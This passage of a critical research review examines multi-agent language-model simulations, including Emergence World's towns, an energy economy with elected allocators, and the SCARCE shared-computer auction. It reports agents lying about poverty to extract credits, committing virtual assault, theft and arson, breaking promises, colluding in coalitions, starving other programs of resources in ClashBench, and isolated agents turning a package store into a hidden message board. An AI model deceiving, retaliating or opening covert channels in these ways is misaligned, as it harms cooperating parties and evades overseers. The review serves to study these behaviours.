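Credits were also very unequally distributed among the mixed town's three survivors, with a Gini coefficient of 0.59, compared with 0.48 in the Claude town and 0.51 in the Gemini town. The coefficient can't exceed 0.67 for three agents, so one survivor must have held about nine-tenths of the credits.

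### Lies and near-unanimous votes

The Claude town had no crimes, but it had more confirmed lies than any other town. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to flag possible deception, then checked each flag against the town's records. In 18 cases, a Claude agent had claimed to be out of credits when it wasn't, typically adding that it would shut down unless someone sent it a credit. The researchers confirmed seven such cases in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town.

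Another 11 flags in the Claude town came from experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how others would react. The researchers did not count these among the 18.

False claims of poverty exploit generosity, and if enough agents make them, the others have good reason to stop giving. This is also a social dilemma, but the crime figures leave it out because lying was not counted as a crime.

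The comparison between towns overstates how badly Claude did. A lie told to five neighbours counts as five cases, and the Claude town's 29 flags came from about six episodes. The Claude town also lasted much longer than Grok's. Its agents told about 1.2 confirmed lies about poverty per day over 15 days, close to the Grok agents' rate of about one per day before they died out.

In the Claude town, the flagging model detected nothing in the first nine days, so a week-long test would have shown no crime or deception.

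The deception counts also contain errors. In the mixed town, only 12 of 28 flags were correct, partly because the flagging model had treated truthful reports of theft and arson as inventions. The researchers also counted a statement about Lux, a resident who didn't exist, as misinformation. But the town hall had approved the creation of Lux and marked the proposal as carried out, and the survivors had written a letter welcoming the new arrival. An agent relying on the official record could therefore have believed the statement.

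The Claude town's 98% approval is also hard to interpret. Emergence AI suggests that the agents were rubber-stamping proposals, although their prompts told them to weigh each one and not just vote in favour. The voting rule probably raised the figure too. A proposal passed automatically after six votes in favour, and the 332 votes average 5.7 per proposal, so some opponents may never have had the chance to vote. Ten copies of one model may also agree more often than a mixed group. Approval was much lower in the mixed town, which fits that explanation, but it is hard to tell whether the lower figure reflects real debate or a failure to agree on anything.

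### Whether neighbours change an agent's conduct

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the agents around it. For each model, they compared the percentage of its actions that broke the rules when it was alongside agents running the same model with the percentage in the mixed town.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
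| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.04% |

The change in Grok's behavior is the best evidence for the claim. The three Grok agents in the mixed town committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions, compared with the roughly 105 they would have committed at the rate in Grok's own town.

Grok's roles, as well as its neighbours, differed between the two towns. In the mixed town, Grok played only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. In its own town it also played Anchor, the conflict mediator, whose instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict" and included physical confrontation as a method. Anchor was central to the fighting from the first day, so some of Grok's apparent improvement in the mixed town may come from not having that role.

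Roles can't fully explain the differences in rule-breaking. Kade, the risk researcher, broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok in the Grok town, but in 0.07% when it ran on Claude in the mixed town. Anchor committed only three violations in the mixed town, where it ran on Gemini. A fairer test of the neighbours' influence would compare the same three Grok roles in both towns.

Even if Grok agents committed fewer violations because of their neighbours, they may not have learned restraint from them. In the Grok town, violence tended to come in chains of retaliation. One agent punched another, the second punched back, and thefts and threats followed. A model that readily hits back will commit many more violations among copies of itself than among agents that rarely attack it.

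Retaliation also explains Claude's small rise in violations. The two Claude agents in the mixed town took 8,168 actions, and three were violations. Kade committed all three on day 10. Flora, an agent running on Gemini, had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, and Kade responded by threatening Flora once and stealing from it twice.

Emergence AI suggests that agents like Kade can "learn" unsafe norms from their peers, but there are other possible explanations. Kade may break the rules only against agents that have attacked it, in which case it would commit no violations in a peaceful town and a few in the mixed town without learning anything. The episode could also have been a rare event unrelated to Kade's neighbours. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town and 1,826 in the Claude town, so a single outburst at a random point would have had a 69% chance of occurring in the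 mixed town.

Two agents also committed most of the violence in the mixed town. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations that Akkil and colleagues attribute to individual agents, while the third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed three. In a town this small, a few agents with unusual histories can therefore determine a model's violation rate.

Crime in the mixed town levelled off late in the run. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but by then seven of the ten had died. Mira had also cast the deciding vote for its own removal, and according to the business news site Verdict, an agent voted to remove itself and its partner after the two turned to arson. If the town had lost its main offenders, crime would have fallen without any change in the other agents' behaviour.

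Mira's removal is still notable because residents voted out an offender, whereas Rehm's fishing agents almost always rejected expulsion when the ballot named the agent to be expelled.

### Conflicting totals and press accounts

The company's post gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. A possible reason is that Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, includes intimidation in its measure of crime, while the paper's stated definition covers only successful punches, thefts and arson. But the paper's breakdown includes the threat among Kade's three violations, so the lower total also contains at least one case of intimidation.

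The paper also attributes 28 acts of arson to Flora in one place and 56 in another. The larger figure is close to the 55 recorded for the whole town, so it may be the town's total given to one agent by mistake. A third total for the mixed town, 600, comes from the unchecked flagging model, which also counted failed attempts and mentions of past crimes. The figure of 237 is the easiest to check because it comes with a count for each agent, but it may not be exact.

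Angelo's (2026) *Fortune* article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, repeats the company's totals of 683, 183 and 2. Angelo correctly describes the Claude town as the only one to maintain both order and its whole population, but a reader could easily miss that everyone in the Gemini town survived too. Following the company's post, Angelo puts Grok's approval rate between 55% and 85%, whereas the paper describes it as high. Neither the article nor the post mentions the Claude agents' lies.

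Other accounts differ more from the paper. Gizmodo reported that the models could create town halls and police stations, but the designers had supplied both. *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), in Shaastra, a magazine from the university IIT Madras, says the result was chaos each time, which doesn't match what happened in the Claude town. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents even has an entry for the simulated arson, *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026).

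Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* says the researchers think agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct traits. That can't be the whole explanation, since five Grok agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. Deception appeared late in the Claude town, which fits the researchers' explanation better.

Akkil and colleagues are more careful about what the experiment can establish, and they make no statistical claims about which model is best. They ran each setup several times and report a consistent overall pattern, but they show only one run per town and don't say how much the numbers varied.

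They also used cheaper models because the runs were long, and describe them as matched by cost. The match looks doubtful, because Sonnet is in the middle of Anthropic's range and the smaller Haiku would have been a closer counterpart to GPT-5-mini. The company has announced a second season with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, though newer models have since overtaken these.

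### Using a contract or making one

The agents in Emergence World started with a five-article constitution. It made voting a duty, set the 70% threshold and described stagnation as "a breach of the Social Contract". The agents had not voted on any of this. In that respect, they were like people born into an existing state, whereas the people in Hobbes's argument have to create one.

The laws that agents added are a better sign of their own initiative. On the first day, the Claude agents passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactive agents, a rule that public research claims must be testable, and a system of reputation scores.

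But their prompts encouraged this. Flora, which proposed the tax, had instructions to push for taxes and penalties and to make doing nothing expensive. The constitution already required proof for claims of progress. Every agent also had a need for influence, which it could restore by getting proposals accepted. The same need gave agents a reason to fight, since the prompt listed punching and intimidation as other ways to gain influence, though it also described violence as criminal.

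The GPT-5-mini agents also received these instructions but never voted, so the instructions alone were not enough. The models differed greatly in how they used the same institutions.

The number of new constitutional articles doesn't show whether agents obeyed them, which Akkil and colleagues treat as a separate question. The Claude agents refrained from theft, arson and assault, but the designers had set those prohibitions. The agents' prompts also described stealing as illegal and risky, so they may have been obeying the prompt more than acting out of loyalty to one another.

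A stronger test would give agents the same needs and actions but no constitution, assigned roles or reward for passing laws. Researchers could then see whether the agents proposed a common rule, and whether they followed it when breaking it would gain them credits. Comparing elected offices with and without real power would help show whether the agents' institutions affect their behaviour. For laws such as the inactivity tax, researchers could leave collection to the agents and check how many paid when they were low on credits.

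## Worlds that supply work and scarcity but no social strategy

Agents in Emergence World had a constitution, assigned roles, and a reward for getting laws passed. Zhang and Shang (2026) left out all three in *AI Agent Economics* to see what agents would do if they could only work, give away energy, talk, and vote.

The experiment consists of 24 worlds, half using GPT models and half using DeepSeek models. Each world has six identical agents and lasts up to 25 days. Each day there are three tasks from a public collection of Google's cybersecurity puzzles. A program checks the answers, and only a correct answer creates new energy. The instructions don't tell agents to be fair, keep promises, form alliances or exploit anyone.

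### One agent's day

An agent's energy changes each day according to a simple sum:

energy at the end = energy at the start − 3 − 0.08 × model calls + rewards for solved tasks + energy received − energy given away

An agent that reaches zero is out. The three tasks pay 14, 22 and 34 units.

Suppose an agent begins its first day with the standard 38 units and makes 25 model calls. The calls use 2 units and the daily charge takes 3, which leaves 33. If the agent gets the middle task and solves it, it has 55. If it then gives 2 units to a neighbour, it ends the day with 53.

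An agent without work runs out of units quickly. Living agents in the 12 main worlds made about 23 calls a day, which used about 4.9 units. At that rate, 38 units last just under eight days.

Six agents together use about 29 units of energy a day, and the three tasks together yield 70. More than enough energy was therefore available, but the agents collected little of it. They submitted 89 answers across the 12 worlds and solved 62 tasks, about five per world, presumably because the puzzles were hard. Agents survived for 11 days on average.

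### Gifts, loans and traded votes

Agents in the main worlds made 86 transfers, averaging 1.6 units each. Two of the 12 worlds had none. In 34 cases the recipient had too little energy to cover the next daily charge, and 30 of those recipients survived it.

Zhang and Shang checked what the agents said against what they did. They counted a loan only if the agents talked of a debt and energy then came back within a day. They counted a vote as traded for work only if a candidate made an offer, the other agent voted for the candidate, the candidate won and the promised task was done, in that order. A search for wording that sounded like a promise found 169 possible promises, while the stricter rules counted 54 promises of work across all 24 worlds.

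By these rules, the main worlds had 18 loans and three votes traded for work. In one deal that failed, agent 5 offered agent 4 a task in return for its support, but after winning the election it gave the tasks to three other agents. Agent 5 later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it." The researchers found only two such breaches, but they counted a promise as broken only if the agent that made it won, handed out the work and had no excuse. They also counted a loan only once energy had come back, so the figures can't show how many borrowers failed to repay.

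The claim that agents need productive work before they will transfer energy is weaker. It rests on a single world without tasks, where agents sent 83 messages and their leaders chose public supplies eight times, but no agent gave another energy. All six agents stopped because they reached a separate limit on model calls, and they all had energy left. Zhang and Shang point out that the agents therefore had energy to give. But no agent was dying for lack of energy, so a gift could not have saved anyone. Two of the 12 worlds with tasks also had no transfers, so one world without any would not be surprising even if work made no difference.

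### A leader with power and a leader without

In six of the main worlds, the agents elected an allocator who decided which agents got the day's tasks. In the other six, the agents also elected an allocator, but the software assigned the tasks at random. The campaigns, votes and title were the same in both groups, so the comparison isolates the effect of the power to allocate work.

Inequality here is the average of two Gini coefficients, one for the tasks each agent had received so far and one for energy. It was 0.085 higher with an allocator (0.122 higher for GPT and 0.047 for DeepSeek). Nearly all of the difference came from energy, where the coefficient was 0.149 higher, compared with 0.020 for tasks. Allocators gave themselves work more often than the random draw gave it to figureheads. But dead agents count as having no energy, so the energy coefficient also reflects deaths.

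Real power also had benefits. It reduced the number of days when work went unallocated by 2.7 per world, and cut the longest time any agent went without a task from 5.7 days to 4.2. Agents in the figurehead worlds never promised anyone a task, so they seem to have understood that the winner had none to give.

The result only just passed Zhang and Shang's preregistered test, which required a p-value of 0.025 or less. For each model, there are 20 ways to label three of the six worlds as allocator worlds, which makes 400 combinations across the two models. Ten of these gave a difference at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is exactly 0.025, and the next possible value was 0.03.

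The evidence would have been nearly the same if the result had missed the threshold by one step, though. The effect was in the same direction for both models, and leaving out any single world still gives an increase between 0.067 and 0.103. Having only three worlds for each combination of model and condition is a bigger limitation. It is fairly likely that power over work raised inequality in these worlds, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and other models might respond differently.

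### Changing the words and changing the consequences

The other 12 worlds all had an allocator and changed one thing each. Four dropped the instruction to survive, although agents still died at zero energy. Four replaced political terms with neutral symbols. In the last four, agents could still see and transfer energy, but running out had no effect. The table compares these 12 worlds with four matching allocator worlds, whose totals are derived from the differences Zhang and Shang report.

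| Four worlds of each kind | Transfers | Transfers that kept an agent going | Loans | Promises of work | Votes traded for work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary allocator | 41 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| No instruction to survive | 46 | 14 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Neutral labels | 47 | 16 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Symbolic energy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 5 |

Changing the wording had little effect on transfers, but transfers nearly stopped when energy no longer mattered. Agents still competed for work. The four symbolic worlds had 89 contested elections, and allocators more often favoured agents that had already had more work.

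This is the study's best evidence that agents respond more to real consequences than to wording, but it comes from very few worlds. Transfers fell by 40, and 39 of that drop came from the two GPT worlds, because the DeepSeek agents had made hardly any transfers to begin with. The rise in promises of work came entirely from the two DeepSeek worlds. So neither model switched from helping others to promising work, although the totals might suggest that.

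Agents in the symbolic worlds also survived longer. All 24 were alive on day 25, which gave them 600 agent-days in which to make promises, compared with about 264 for four ordinary worlds at the main experiment's average. Promises per agent-day therefore rose by a factor of about 1.8, while total promises rose by a factor of about four.

Loans also fell from 12 to 1 in both cases when the wording changed. This may be chance, since all 12 had come from two GPT worlds, but the drop is too large to count as evidence that wording made no difference. Neutral labels may also have hidden little, because an election is easy to recognise under another name. Language models are getting better at recognising experiments. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, older models recognised 50.8% of a smaller sample of experiments, well below the rate for recent models.

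A separate experiment had mixed results. In *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026), 540 agents drew supplies from a shared store for eight periods. In one version, the amount an agent took had no later effect. In another, each agent began with a reserve of 50, used up 20 per period and was removed if the reserve ran out. To last all eight periods, an agent had to take at least (8 × 20 − 50)/8 = 13.75 per period on average.

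Under threat of removal, agents running on Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro described strategies much closer to what they needed to survive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents didn't change theirs. They took 13.4 per period on average, and 13 of 60 went bankrupt. Taking more would have harmed nobody, because the program granted every request in full and the store could never collapse. The agents understandably acted on the prompt's description of a shared store, but at the expense of their own survival. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that their world contained no real dilemma. The second version also showed agents a running balance, so the threat may not be what changed the Llama and Nova agents' strategies.

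In the Energy Society, Hansen and colleagues got agents to donate by changing the sentence that stated their objective. The finding that consequences outweigh wording therefore doesn't extend to every instruction, though it seems sound for reminders to survive and for political titles, at least where agents can still see what happens when their energy runs out.

### Coding agents sharing one computer

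The agents in these worlds had little to do apart from solving puzzles and dealing with each other. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) studied agents for whom negotiation was a means of getting a long job done. They analysed more than 1,500 records of the agents' work, from eight models.

Five workers each have to rebuild a different program, given only a version they can run and its documentation. They need time on a single shared computer to see what the program does or to test their own code. Each worker typically has 25 minutes and 1,000 credits per program, and a run covers up to four programs in a row. A worker can hold the computer for at most five minutes at a time. Time spent waiting in the queue counts toward the worker's deadline, but time spent negotiating does not.

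In each round, workers state which place in the queue they want, for how long, and how much they will pay. They can then exchange private messages, and each casts a ballot ranking everyone. The software turns the ballots into a schedule, and each worker pays its own bid whatever place it gets.

Workers are instructed to rank mainly by price, which can't settle a tie. In one round, all five wanted the first 120-second slot. One bid 500, three bid 250 and one bid 220. The last in line would wait 480 seconds, almost a third of a 25-minute deadline. The three tied workers would each pay 250 whether they went second or fourth, so they had good reason to bargain. One of them agreed to go third in return for support in a later round.

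The table shows the percentage of rounds in which language-model judges found each kind of behaviour during a single program. A coalition here means an explicit agreement between workers that extends to later rounds.

| Model | Returning favours | Forming coalitions | Protecting a reputation | Making or citing rules | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | 30 | 19 | 44 |
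| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 27 | 6 | 5 | 26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 16 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The newer large models made deals with particular partners, while the older and smaller ones mostly used standard scheduling rules. Longer reasoning made GPT-5.6 Luna's tactics more varied but did not produce favours, reputations or coalitions.

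These figures mostly describe what agents wrote, whereas Zhang and Shang required events to back it up. That matters because agents can claim to be generous when they aren't. Kumar and colleagues note that a worker with a losing bid may call its unavoidable low place a "concession". If another worker later makes a concession in return, the exchange looks like reciprocity even though the first worker gave up nothing.

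### Deals and precedents that lasted

Some agents did keep commitments that went against their immediate interests. In one GLM-5.3 run, worker 2 gave way to worker 5 in a tie, on the understanding that worker 2 would have priority in the next one. They tied again in round 4, at 350 credits for 240 seconds. Worker 5 pressed for first place in its messages, but in its private reasoning it put worker 2 first because of the earlier deal.

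Workers in a Kimi K3 run built a more general rule. They broke ties in price by shorter job, then by closer deadline, then by seniority. In round 31, two workers tied at 1,000 credits, and the one with the longer job argued that its closer deadline should count for more this time. The other replied that "a convention that only binds when it favors you isn't a convention", and that it had accepted the same rule when it lost under it in round 19.

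Two other workers sided with the rule, though they had no usable time left and so did not stand to gain from the order. This resembles a norm more than most behaviour in simulations does, because agents with no stake in the dispute held another agent to a shared standard. However, they had to rank the rivals somehow, and they lost nothing by enforcing the rule.

The rule also went against the designers' instructions to keep remaining deadlines private, because workers disclosed their deadlines and used them to decide who went first. In a GLM-5.2 run, the highest bidder, at 300 credits, gave first place to a worker that had bid 250 and had less than a second to spare, which agents that were only carrying out the auction would not have done.

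### What memory contributed

When GLM-5.3 workers could remember earlier rounds, they returned favours in 18% of rounds and formed coalitions in 27%. Without that memory, they did neither, and they showed no loyalty to coalitions or concern for reputation.

Agents can't honour a deal they don't remember, so removing their history was certain to cause some drop. But the prompt also included an instruction for workers without a history not to act as though anyone had said anything earlier. The zeros may be partly due to the model following this instruction. A fairer test would remove the history without mentioning it in the prompt.

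The memory system also helped rules last. A separate language model summarized old rounds for the workers, with instructions to preserve conditional promises, references to past conduct and agreed ways of breaking ties. The agents came up with the promises and rules, but the designers chose to preserve them, whereas people who write down their laws make that choice themselves.

### Bidding wars and exclusion

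Many of the relationships didn't last. As runs went on, favours and coalitions became rarer and bids rose. In runs where workers couldn't revise their bids, the median winning bid rose between the first and last quarter from 350 to 625 for GLM-5.3 and from 300 to 875 for Kimi K3.

The reports that workers received after each program may have caused part of this decline, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. The reports listed strategies to drop and counted any strategy that hadn't led to a finished program as a failure. No worker of any model finished its first program, so even a good arrangement for sharing the computer would have counted as a failure.

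When workers could revise their bids during a negotiation, the share of negotiating turns in which they made or cited general rules rose from 33% on the first program to 73% on the third. With fixed bids, it fell from 48% to 37%. The researchers suggest that workers who could keep changing their bids turned to rules to avoid endless haggling.

Cooperation between two workers could be unfair to a third. Coalition members favoured each other over an outsider with a similar claim in 2% of rounds with Claude Opus 5, 3% with Kimi K3 and 6% with GLM-5.2. Taking turns at the front of the queue can also be collusion, as when companies rig auctions by agreeing whose turn it is to win.

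Extra starting money had different effects in different models. When one GLM-5.3 worker started with 1,500 credits instead of 1,000, it came first in 45% of rounds while it was rich, but in only 11% once it had spent most of the money. The richer GPT-5.6 Luna worker came first in 84% of rounds while it was rich and in 53% when it had nearly run out of money.

There is no overall rate of broken promises, and nobody tested whether workers would punish a cheat. The researchers haven't compared the rules with a central scheduler, so it is not known whether the rules helped.

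### What the designers still supplied

In both experiments the designers supplied the main institution, and the agents added smaller ones to it. Zhang and Shang provided elections and an office with power over work. The agents came up with trading votes for tasks, an old political practice that their training text surely describes. Kumar and colleagues provided an auction, and the agents added ways of breaking ties, alternation and exceptions for urgent cases. Putting the shortest job first is also a textbook rule, so the agents may have taken such ideas from training text, but specific debts, such as worker 5 owing worker 2 a turn, could not have come from there.

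The objection that the designers supplied the institution is weaker here than for *Artificial Leviathan*, where the rules made a single ruler the only stable outcome. Here the rules allowed many outcomes, and some worlds had no loans, promises or traded votes. The designers' rules still matter a great deal, a point *Artificial Institutions* (2026) makes about markets by keeping the agents, values and costs fixed and changing only the rules of exchange.

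Both designs also ruled out theft. Energy moved only when its owner gave it away, and a worker could use the shared computer only on its turn. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what coding agents do without such protection. It gave an agent a task that needed something another program was already using, such as disk space or a graphics processor. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its task and the other program failed. Telling agents not to disturb existing tasks reduced this but didn't stop it. The other program couldn't bargain or retaliate, so the result doesn't reliably show how two agents would treat each other. But it suggests that the peaceful queue in SCARCE depended heavily on the software that enforced it.

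Agents decide more for themselves in less controlled settings. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the internet for about 12 weeks with limited budgets and no fixed objective. They report that a social structure emerged and that the agents earned their first outside income.

A closer parallel is an incident at OpenAI that Kumar and colleagues describe, citing an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. They invented signals such as HOLD and VETO for managing shared files, and pressed one another to keep earlier commitments. Nobody had given them a bargaining procedure or even a way to talk. Because investigators reconstructed events afterwards, the incident can't show what made the conventions last or whether the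 agents would have kept them when threatened with a loss.
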